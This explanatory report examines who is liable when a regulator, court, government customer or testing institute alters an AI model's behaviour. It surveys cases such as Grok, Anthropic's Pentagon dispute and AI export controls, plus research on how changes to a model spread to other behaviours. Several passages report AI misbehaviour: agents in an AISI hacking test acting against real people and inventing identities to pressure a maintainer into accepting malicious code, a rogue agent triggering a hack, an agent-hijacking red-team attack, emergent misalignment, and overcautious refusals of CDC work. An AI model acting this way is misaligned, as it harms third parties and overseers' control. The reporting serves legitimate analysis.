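# Who is responsible for an AI system's behaviour after an overseer has changed it

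## What does it mean for an overseer to change an AI system?

Liability law determines who must pay when a product or a person's conduct injures someone. Liability is harder to assign for an AI system when the company that trained it is not the only party that has shaped its behaviour. Regulators and courts can order a company to make a model refuse certain requests or to withdraw a feature. Government customers can press for looser restrictions, and testing institutes can switch off a safety filter to see how the model behaves without it. If the changed system later causes a loss, the company and the overseer may both have contributed, and a court has to decide how much of the loss each is liable for.

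The developer is the company that trained the model and supplies it. An overseer is a regulator, court, government customer, public testing institute or private auditor with power over, or access to, a model it did not build. A regulator or court can compel a developer to act, while a government customer has to bargain, though with a large budget. Public institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work largely by agreement with developers, and an auditor has whatever access its contract provides. One government can hold several of these roles at once. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, put export controls on two models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, while the Pentagon was already in a contract dispute with the company, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration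 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### What an overseer can alter

An overseer can change an AI model or the system built around it, which is the product people use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

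The lightest change is to the standing instructions, text that the developer places before every conversation and users normally never see. These instructions can set the tone, rule out subjects or specify how the model handles a delicate request. An engineer can rewrite them in minutes and restore the old wording just as quickly.

Many of the filters around a model are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of harm and block the ones they flag. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. An overseer that makes a filter stricter will therefore usually block more legitimate work too.

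The weights are the numbers that fix the strength of the connections in the model's neural network. Training sets these numbers, and a developer changes them by training the model further, for instance on examples of the desired answers, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, as Bengio and colleagues explain. The developer can't remove a behaviour by deleting a line of code, and because the model uses the same weights for every task, training meant to alter one behaviour may shift others.

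Tools let a model act. A model with a browser, a memory and a computer to operate becomes what developers call an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Giving a model a tool or taking one away can matter as much as retraining it, because a model that can only write text cannot itself break into a website.

Availability covers who may use the model and where. The export controls of June 12, 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on July 1. Such an order can cause a customer who depends on the model to lose money even if the weights and instructions stay the same.

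### Five degrees of involvement

An overseer can bring about the same change to a filter by pointing out a weakness or by dictating the fix, but its role is very different in each case. There are five degrees of involvement, and an overseer's share of responsibility plausibly grows as it takes over more of the decision.

In the mildest case, the overseer reports a flaw and the developer decides what to do about it. In July 2025 CAISI was red-teaming ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. The testers combined two security holes they had found with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked in about half of attempts and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within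 one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI meanwhile sent the company more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes, to some with changes to its policy enforcement, and to some with further training of its classifiers. OpenAI chose the remedy each time, but the two teams met roughly every week for months, and advice given that often may start to influence the design.

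The next form of oversight is approval, in which the developer proposes a change or a release and the overseer allows, refuses or delays it. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to around 20 companies whose participation the US government had approved, a limit OpenAI said the government had requested, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch early in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). How far a developer can refuse such a request is disputed. The review is based on *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, whose text disclaims any mandatory licence for new models, but the Center for American Progress says the practice amounts to licensing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the administration had still not published its review framework in October.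 Without the framework, an approval is hard to rely on later, because outsiders can hardly tell what the government checked, and an approval based on a model's hacking ability is no assurance about its medical advice.

A result order states what the model must achieve and leaves the method to the developer. On January 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of sexual images of children and of intimate images made without consent. The letter followed the spread of such material from Grok, xAI's model, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Such a letter carries the threat of a lawsuit, but only a court can make its demands binding. xAI could respond by adding a filter, retraining the model or withdrawing image generation altogether.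 If it chose a clumsy method that hurt someone, xAI would be responsible for that choice.

That reply is no longer available when the order specifies the change itself, such as a particular instruction text, filter or training step. Clear public examples are scarce. The closest is an order by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against Rytr, a company with an AI writing tool. The FTC alleged that the tool helped people to post fake reviews. *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI* (Parker Poe, 2025) reports that Rytr settled without admitting liability and accepted a ban on offering any AI service capable of generating consumer reviews or testimonials, and that the FTC set the order aside in December 2025. The ban went further than requiring a result, because it specified which function Rytr had to remove, but it left the method to Rytr. Such precision matters legally. Under the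 US government contractor defence, for example, a supplier can avoid liability for state-law injury claims over a design that the federal government approved in reasonably precise terms.

The last degree is the direct edit, where the overseer itself changes the model or its safeguards. AISI did this in July 2026, when it gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It switched off the developers' classifiers and opened access to the live internet, both common practice in tests of a model's maximum capabilities. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found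 no resulting harm.

If the maintainer had said yes, it would have been hard to decide who was to blame. Anthropic trained the model that did most of this. AISI removed the filter, supplied the internet connection and, in some runs, misworded the task so that it looked unsolvable by permitted means. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, but it also reports that agents acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could switch the classifiers off only because the developers trusted it with that power. If an overseer goes further and retrains a model, it may also be argued that the overseer has made a substantial modification, which is a change large enough for the law to treat the overseer as the maker of a new product.

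Real cases can fall between the degrees. The export controls on Fable 5, which followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past its safeguards, restricted only its availability. But before the government lifted them, Anthropic trained a new classifier, "working closely with the government". The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic's account doesn't describe an order to build it, but a company whose product is off the market until the authorities are satisfied is not entirely free to choose its remedy. If the classifier blocks an urgent and legitimate security repair, Anthropic and the government will probably give different accounts of how it came to be built.

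### The legal vocabulary

Liability, in the sense that matters to a victim, is a duty to pay compensation. A regulator's fine goes to the state instead, and a regulator can often impose one even if nobody has been harmed. Liability also differs from moral blame, since a company may owe compensation for a defective product even if it was careful. The law may also protect a public body from having to pay for its carelessness. AISI's admission about its test design is relevant to blame and might serve as evidence, but it does not oblige AISI to pay anyone.

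Courts have decided few cases about AI harm, so lawyers mostly reason from older rules. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a helpful guide to English law. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, and the law firm A&O Shearman summarises it in *AI liability*. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between the companies involved. Anyone without a contract would mainly rely on negligence. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, and thereby caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss.

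The taskforce doubts that the developer of a general-purpose model owes such a duty for uses it could not foresee. It also thinks that a company that builds an application on a model may be more likely to owe one if it has been issuing updates to address risks. A&O Shearman find this somewhat surprising, since it seems to penalise conscientious companies. The taskforce was writing about software suppliers, but a claimant might try to apply the same reasoning to an overseer that keeps intervening in a model. It is unclear whether a court would accept that argument.

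Under strict product liability, the maker pays if a defect in its product caused the injury, however much care it took. American courts treat a product as defective if it has a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. In English law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. That test comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which generally covers AI built into a physical product, such as a self-driving car, but not software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has announced a review of that gap.

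Either route requires causation. Under the usual "but for" test, a defendant's act caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. For a changed model, this means establishing what the unchanged model would have done. The taskforce considers the test workable in many AI cases and suggests experiments that compare a system's behaviour under different inputs or guardrails. If a defendant failed to keep records that would have settled the point, a court may draw inferences against that defendant. English judges have occasionally relaxed the test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), scientific evidence could not establish the cause, and it was enough that the defendant had materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman note that judges have not yet relaxed the test outside personal injury cases.

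Two further rules can end a claim that would otherwise succeed. Immunity bars a suit against a particular party, usually a government, even if that party was at fault. Preemption means that federal law overrides conflicting US state law, including injury claims. In disputes over a changed model, immunity would mostly protect the overseer and preemption the developer. It is not yet settled how far preemption will extend to AI. In March 2026, the White House proposed a framework for federal legislation that would override some state AI law but let states keep their authority over child protection, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026).

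The remaining terms describe how a loss is divided among several parties. Suppose a court puts the loss at £1 million and holds the developer 40% responsible and the overseer 60%. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole million from either. If the developer pays it, it can claim £600,000 back from the overseer, which is called contribution. An indemnity is a promise, normally in a contract, to reimburse another party for what it has to pay, and it could shift the entire sum. The taskforce gives the example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic AI. The trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even after taking every reasonable precaution, and would then have to seek contribution from the developer. If the overseer in the first example were immune, the developer would probably bear the overseer's £600,000, or, in a place where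 each party owes only its own share, the victim would.

### The gap

These rules matter a great deal in the United States because the administration has chosen to rely on them. Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law will do more for AI safety than new regulation would. Legal experts told her that few precedents define who pays for the damage an AI agent does, even when the victims are clear. Their doubts concern the ordinary case, in which a developer supplies the model and a customer deploys it.

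An overseer adds a third party, which gives the developer a new defence against a claim. The developer can say that it did as it was told and had no lawful way to refuse. The overseer can say that it neither built nor sold the product, and a public overseer can add that nobody may sue it without its consent. A court could accept both defences, and the victim would then have nobody to sue despite a proven injury.

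## Have authorities already changed how AI models behave?

Authorities have changed how AI models behave, though mostly through changes to the product around the model. Since 2023, regulators and courts have made AI companies add age checks, keep filters running and restrict features, and government customers have pressed them to rewrite contracts. Authorities usually said what had to stop and left the engineering to the company. Hardly any said who would be liable if the fix itself caused harm.

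### Early orders in Italy and in the courts

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in the country. In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, ask users their age, and let people object to the use of their data in training. It also had to let people correct false statements that ChatGPT made about them, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April.

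Only the condition about false statements came close to addressing the model's behaviour. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not yet correct such statements, so it offered erasure instead. The other conditions concerned the sign-up page, the privacy notice and the handling of data. This was mainly a result order. It also specified a few changes, but none prescribed how to retrain the model. If a child had got past the age check and come to harm, OpenAI could hardly have blamed the Garante, which asked for the check but did not build it.

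The closest thing to a consent order on a chatbot's behaviour comes from a copyright case. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic because Claude reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025 a federal judge in California approved an agreement in which Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against this and apply them to future models. Anthropic may change how the guardrails work as long as they stay as effective, and it must investigate if the publishers report a failure. The court holds Anthropic to guardrails that Anthropic designed, so the agreement falls between an order to achieve a result and an order to make a specified change. If a guardrail wrongly blocks something, Anthropic can say the agreement bars it from weakening the guardrail, but it cannot attribute the design to the court.

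In November 2025, in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, a Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the users who had typed the prompts. The judgment was open to appeal, and it dealt with harm from the original model, so it gives little guidance on responsibility for harm that the remedy itself might cause. The FTC's order against Rytr, since withdrawn, is a related case.

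### Grok's image editing

Many authorities responded when sexualised images from Grok spread at the start of 2026. On January 2, India's IT ministry wrote to X, the social network on which Grok runs, giving it 72 hours to report what action it had taken. The ministry warned that X could lose the immunity Indian law gives platforms for what their users post. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok about a week later. On January 12, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general sent the letter to xAI on January 16, and the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on January 26.

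The company first limited Grok's image features on X to paying subscribers. On January 14 it announced technical measures to stop Grok on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. X had therefore announced its main fix two days before California sent its letter.

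That timing would complicate a later lawsuit. Suppose the new filter also blocks images that a burns clinic needs. xAI could truthfully say that governments forced it to act, but it could not easily name the one that did. Each government wanted a result or threatened a penalty, and xAI chose the method. Indonesia and Malaysia acted directly, but they blocked access to the model without changing it. Only India, in its warning about immunity, made clear that it would hold the company responsible.

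### Buying "unbiased" models

A government can also influence a model by refusing to buy it. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", which covers factual accuracy and candour about uncertainty. It must also show "ideological neutrality", which means its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to write these conditions into contracts.

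This specification is very loose. Two developers could train their models in opposite directions and both sincerely claim to have made them more neutral. The looseness is deliberate, because the executive order tells officials to avoid over-prescription and give suppliers latitude. For example, a supplier can show compliance by disclosing its standing instructions or test results, and officials are to avoid demanding specific model weights where practicable. In effect, the government orders a result and enforces that order as a customer.

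The one cost the executive order assigns is that of removing a model. If a supplier breaks the terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for the removal. This provision applies only between the agency and the supplier, so it does not help a member of the public who loses a benefit because an official got a wrong answer from a model that its developer had adjusted for neutrality.

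### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic was much more specific, but it concerned the contract, not the model. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the two lawsuits that followed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Claude Gov keeps only a limited monitor, which scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

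Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its contracts for AI services.

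Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based part of his argument on reliability, writing in emails to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also thought that Claude, if used for domestic surveillance, might collect more about Americans than its user intended. If Anthropic had then signed and a weapon running Claude had killed the wrong people, the emails would be evidence in an injury case that the company foresaw the danger, but also that it had warned the Pentagon and the Pentagon had insisted.

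On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act. That law lets the president direct private industry for national defence and includes an immunity clause for companies acting under its orders.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examines what that second threat could legally achieve. Rozenshtein is a law professor who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, but his analysis partly supports both sides. The act clearly lets the government put its orders for an existing product ahead of other customers' orders. It is much less clear that the government can make a company supply something it does not sell, and the default regulation lets a company refuse an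 order for such an item. So a court would first have to decide whether the Pentagon was asking for the same product or a new one.

If the Pentagon wanted only to remove the contract terms, it could argue that Claude's weights and abilities stayed the same. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win, but that the act's broad wording on the conditions of supply arguably favours the government.

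Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point to the act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. Against that, Rozenshtein cites the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, although the FBI was relying on a weaker statute. Anthropic could also argue that how it trains a model is a form of speech and that forced retraining would make the company express values it rejects, though the courts have not settled that point.

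The same distinction matters for liability. If a company only drops contract terms, the model stays the same, so a court has no altered behaviour to trace. The dispute is then over who chose to put the model to a use for which its developer thought it unfit. After forced retraining, a court would also have to ask what the original model would have done and how closely the government had dictated the training. Among the five degrees, the "any lawful use" clause counts as a specified change to the terms of use. The Pentagon never ordered retraining, which would have been either a result order or a specified change to the model, depending on how detailed the order was.

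Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He did not use the Defense Production Act. The two sides kept talking, and on March 4, a day after the formal determination, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

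The evidence did not support the warning in Michael's memo backing the designation that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, the deployed model does not change on its own, and updating it means training a replacement. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each replacement before approving it, and Anthropic responds to their feedback and requests. This process combines reported flaws and approval, the two mildest degrees, and it means the Pentagon knows a good deal about any model that later fails.

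Michael also said that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its two prohibitions if the Pentagon phoned for permission in real time. He took this as a claim to a role in military decisions. Approving particular operations would have made it harder for Anthropic to say afterwards that the customer alone chose how its model was used.

The same order includes one small case of a government customer getting the behaviour it wanted. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. After the agency reported the problem, Anthropic worked with the government and its partners until the agency could use the model for its work, apparently without anyone discussing liability.

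### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for the company on August 27, 2026. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the first statute. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government had already appealed against her March preliminary injunction, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*.

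The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite conclusion on September 25, by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile acts. The majority held that the Act did not require bad intent and that what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might redesign Claude not to perform functions the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

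The nature of the technology seems to have influenced the judges. At the May hearing, Katsas said the model remained unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model, so the argument would apply equally to every supplier.

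Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as aimed at deception and warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce limits in its own contract that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, shares that worry. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm.

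Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon had already stopped using Anthropic's products, including Claude, by early October, about two months later than planned, and turned to companies such as OpenAI and Google, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, which cites the BBC.

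Neither court had to decide who would be responsible for an injury, but the D.C. Circuit's reasoning may affect the answer. It creates a commercial reason for suppliers to give up any power to restrict or alter a model after delivery, and a supplier without that power can more plausibly blame the customer for what happens next. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials have described early deployments of "military-tuned" models. If a supplier does this tuning to the Pentagon's requirements, the Pentagon is giving a result order or specifying a change, whereas tuning the model in-house is a direct edit.

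### The American arrangements of autumn 2026

Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the Trump administration has preferred agreements with AI companies to regulation, and that the vice president praised this choice at the launch of the White House accord on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

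On December 3 the companies and the president's AI task force set deadlines for four of the task force's goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

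None of these goals requires a change to any particular model. An auditor may well find a flaw and report it, which is the mildest degree of involvement. The goals announced so far do not deal with liability, including what an auditor would owe to an injured person. Because the accord is not binding, a company that changes a model to satisfy it will struggle to argue later that the law required the change.

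The pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 is a form of approval and has more force. Critics call it de facto licensing. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner listed other unclear points, including which models it covers and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments.

If the framework does restrict sharing, AISI might not get to test an American model before its release, and a flaw that British testers would have caught could reach the public. Anyone harmed by the flaw might then argue that the restriction contributed to their loss. The framework's text has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers such a claim.

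A bill before Congress would give authorities a stronger power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue in a security test and set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

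The bill has not become law. In late November Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the short session before newly elected members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A shutdown order would be a crude specified change that left the developer little discretion about the method. The order could itself cause harm, for example if a hospital depended on the model, and the powers described in public so far do not settle who would bear that loss. The definition of what triggers an order could also matter in litigation, because an official finding that a model did something its developer never intended might help a victim prove a defect.

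### Which degrees are common, and which are rare

Most of the publicly known cases, from Italy to Grok, are result orders or threats that amount to them. Approval became important only in 2026, when the US government began to delay releases. Reported flaws are probably more common than either, but they rarely become public unless the company or the testers choose to describe them, so any count would be too low.

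Authorities have rarely specified particular changes, and those they have specified concern age checks, existing filters, contract wording or availability. There is no clear public example of an authority dictating a training step. Direct edits are known mainly from testing, where institutes switch off safeguards for an experiment. No overseer is known to have retrained a model that then went into general use, unless the military tuning turns out to be an example.

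Authorities have good reasons to keep their instructions general. Few have access to a model's weights or the staff to redesign it, and an official who specifies a fix takes on some of the blame if it fails. But general instructions make it harder for developers to pass responsibility to the overseer, because a company has the best chance of doing that when it can show an exact instruction. So far, authorities have almost never given one.

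## Can anyone tell whether the overseer's change caused the failure?

Experts can sometimes tell if the old version of the model still exists. They can run the old and new versions through the same incident thousands of times and see whether the new one fails more often. The two failure rates give an estimate of how likely it is that the change caused the failure. If the old version is gone, or the failure is too rare to reproduce, a court has to rely on weaker evidence.

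Experts need such a comparison because nobody can tell from the wording of a change what else it will affect. Experiments since 2025 have shown that an order about computer code may also affect the medical advice a model gives, though a judge might reasonably assume otherwise.

### Small changes with distant effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for Python code with code that had a security hole, and did not mention it. The trained model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did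 not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the training examples more likely, and many different adjustments would do that. A model trained on insecure code can learn to write insecure code when someone asks for Python, or it can learn to behave in general like an assistant that wishes its users harm. Both fit the examples, but the second also affects every other task. *Follow the Gradient* cites research suggesting that the second is more stable and fits the examples better.

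The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. The trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model.

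The effect extends well beyond programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained copies of the model on wrong answers in one field at a time. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten ways to make money fast, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtle errors, which a reviewer would be less likely to notice, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

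Other models are less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, on insecure code. They trained each model twice with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training, and scored 720 answers from each trained version. Only two models, both very large, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned in only one run. A developer could therefore carry out the same order twice, with the same data, and get a harmful model only once.

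The misalignment also appeared late, after the models had learned 93% of the task on average, so the developer could usually have avoided it by stopping training early. A victim could use this against a developer that followed a result order, because the developer decided how long to train even if the order made retraining necessary.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was highly sensitive to minor features of the training data, such as answer length. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and tested each on 3,202 items. On their scale, where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, and the two newest models shifted least. But they trained each combination only once, and the model with the smallest shift has an unusual architecture that may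 have limited what the training could change.

These experiments show that distant effects are possible. They are much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary order would produce them, because the researchers deliberately trained models on bad examples and a regulator would normally ask for good ones.

### Unlearning, refusals and steering

An overseer is more likely to order a developer to remove something. Unlearning is further training that makes a model lose particular knowledge, such as private data or instructions for a weapon. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made two small open models forget 100 different sets of Wikipedia passages. When they tested one combination of model and method with quiz questions, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the passages the model was meant to forget, 3.6 points on related passages and 2.9 points on unrelated subjects. Two gentler methods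 did far less damage but also removed far less of the targeted knowledge.

The loss of related knowledge causes the most trouble in subjects with both harmful and legitimate uses. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several recent benchmarks in which standard unlearning methods had difficulty suppressing hazardous answers without damaging closely related harmless knowledge. For instance, a model that has unlearned how to grow a pathogen might give a hospital laboratory worse advice.

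Steering changes a model without retraining it, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it answers. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scored 67 behaviours in three open models. Steering one behaviour shifted between 22 and 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the 990 unintended changes that *SteeringSafety* (2025) classifies, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero.

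The evidence on refusals is more reassuring. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request by filtering refusals out of its training data. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas (it might suggest suicide to a vulnerable user, for example), but its answers were not malicious in general. So if a government customer had a model's refusals removed, the resulting harm might be close to the subject of its demand. It is harder to prove that a change did not affect refusals. Engineers often check whether a steering pattern resembles the model's internal pattern for refusing, but Ong and colleagues found that this check did not predict the effect on refusals.

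### What xAI found when Grok went wrong

Rewriting an AI system's standing instructions can have equally surprising results, even though the weights stay the same. This happened with xAI's Grok three times in 2025. No overseer was involved, but xAI's statements show how a developer looks for a cause.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could see this because xAI had made Grok's instructions public, and xAI reversed the change after they pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025).

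At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone made an unauthorised change to the instructions for Grok on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish Grok's instructions and monitor its answers around the clock. VentureBeat noted that the company did not say who was responsible or exactly what the change contained.

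The July incident is more instructive because the instructions looked fairly harmless. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", until xAI disabled it. xAI then ran "multiple ablations and experiments", removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three passages that xAI blamed. They told Grok to speak bluntly even if that offended "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and stay engaging. xAI concluded that these passages had led Grok to echo the extremist posts it was replying to.

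None of the three passages mentions Hitler, and an overseer could have asked for at least the last two in good faith. xAI's method was sound in principle, but the company's statement includes no failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge how much each passage contributed.

### The rerun test

A court would need a more formal version of what xAI did. A model's output is normally partly random, so the same request can produce a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Running each version only once therefore proves very little.

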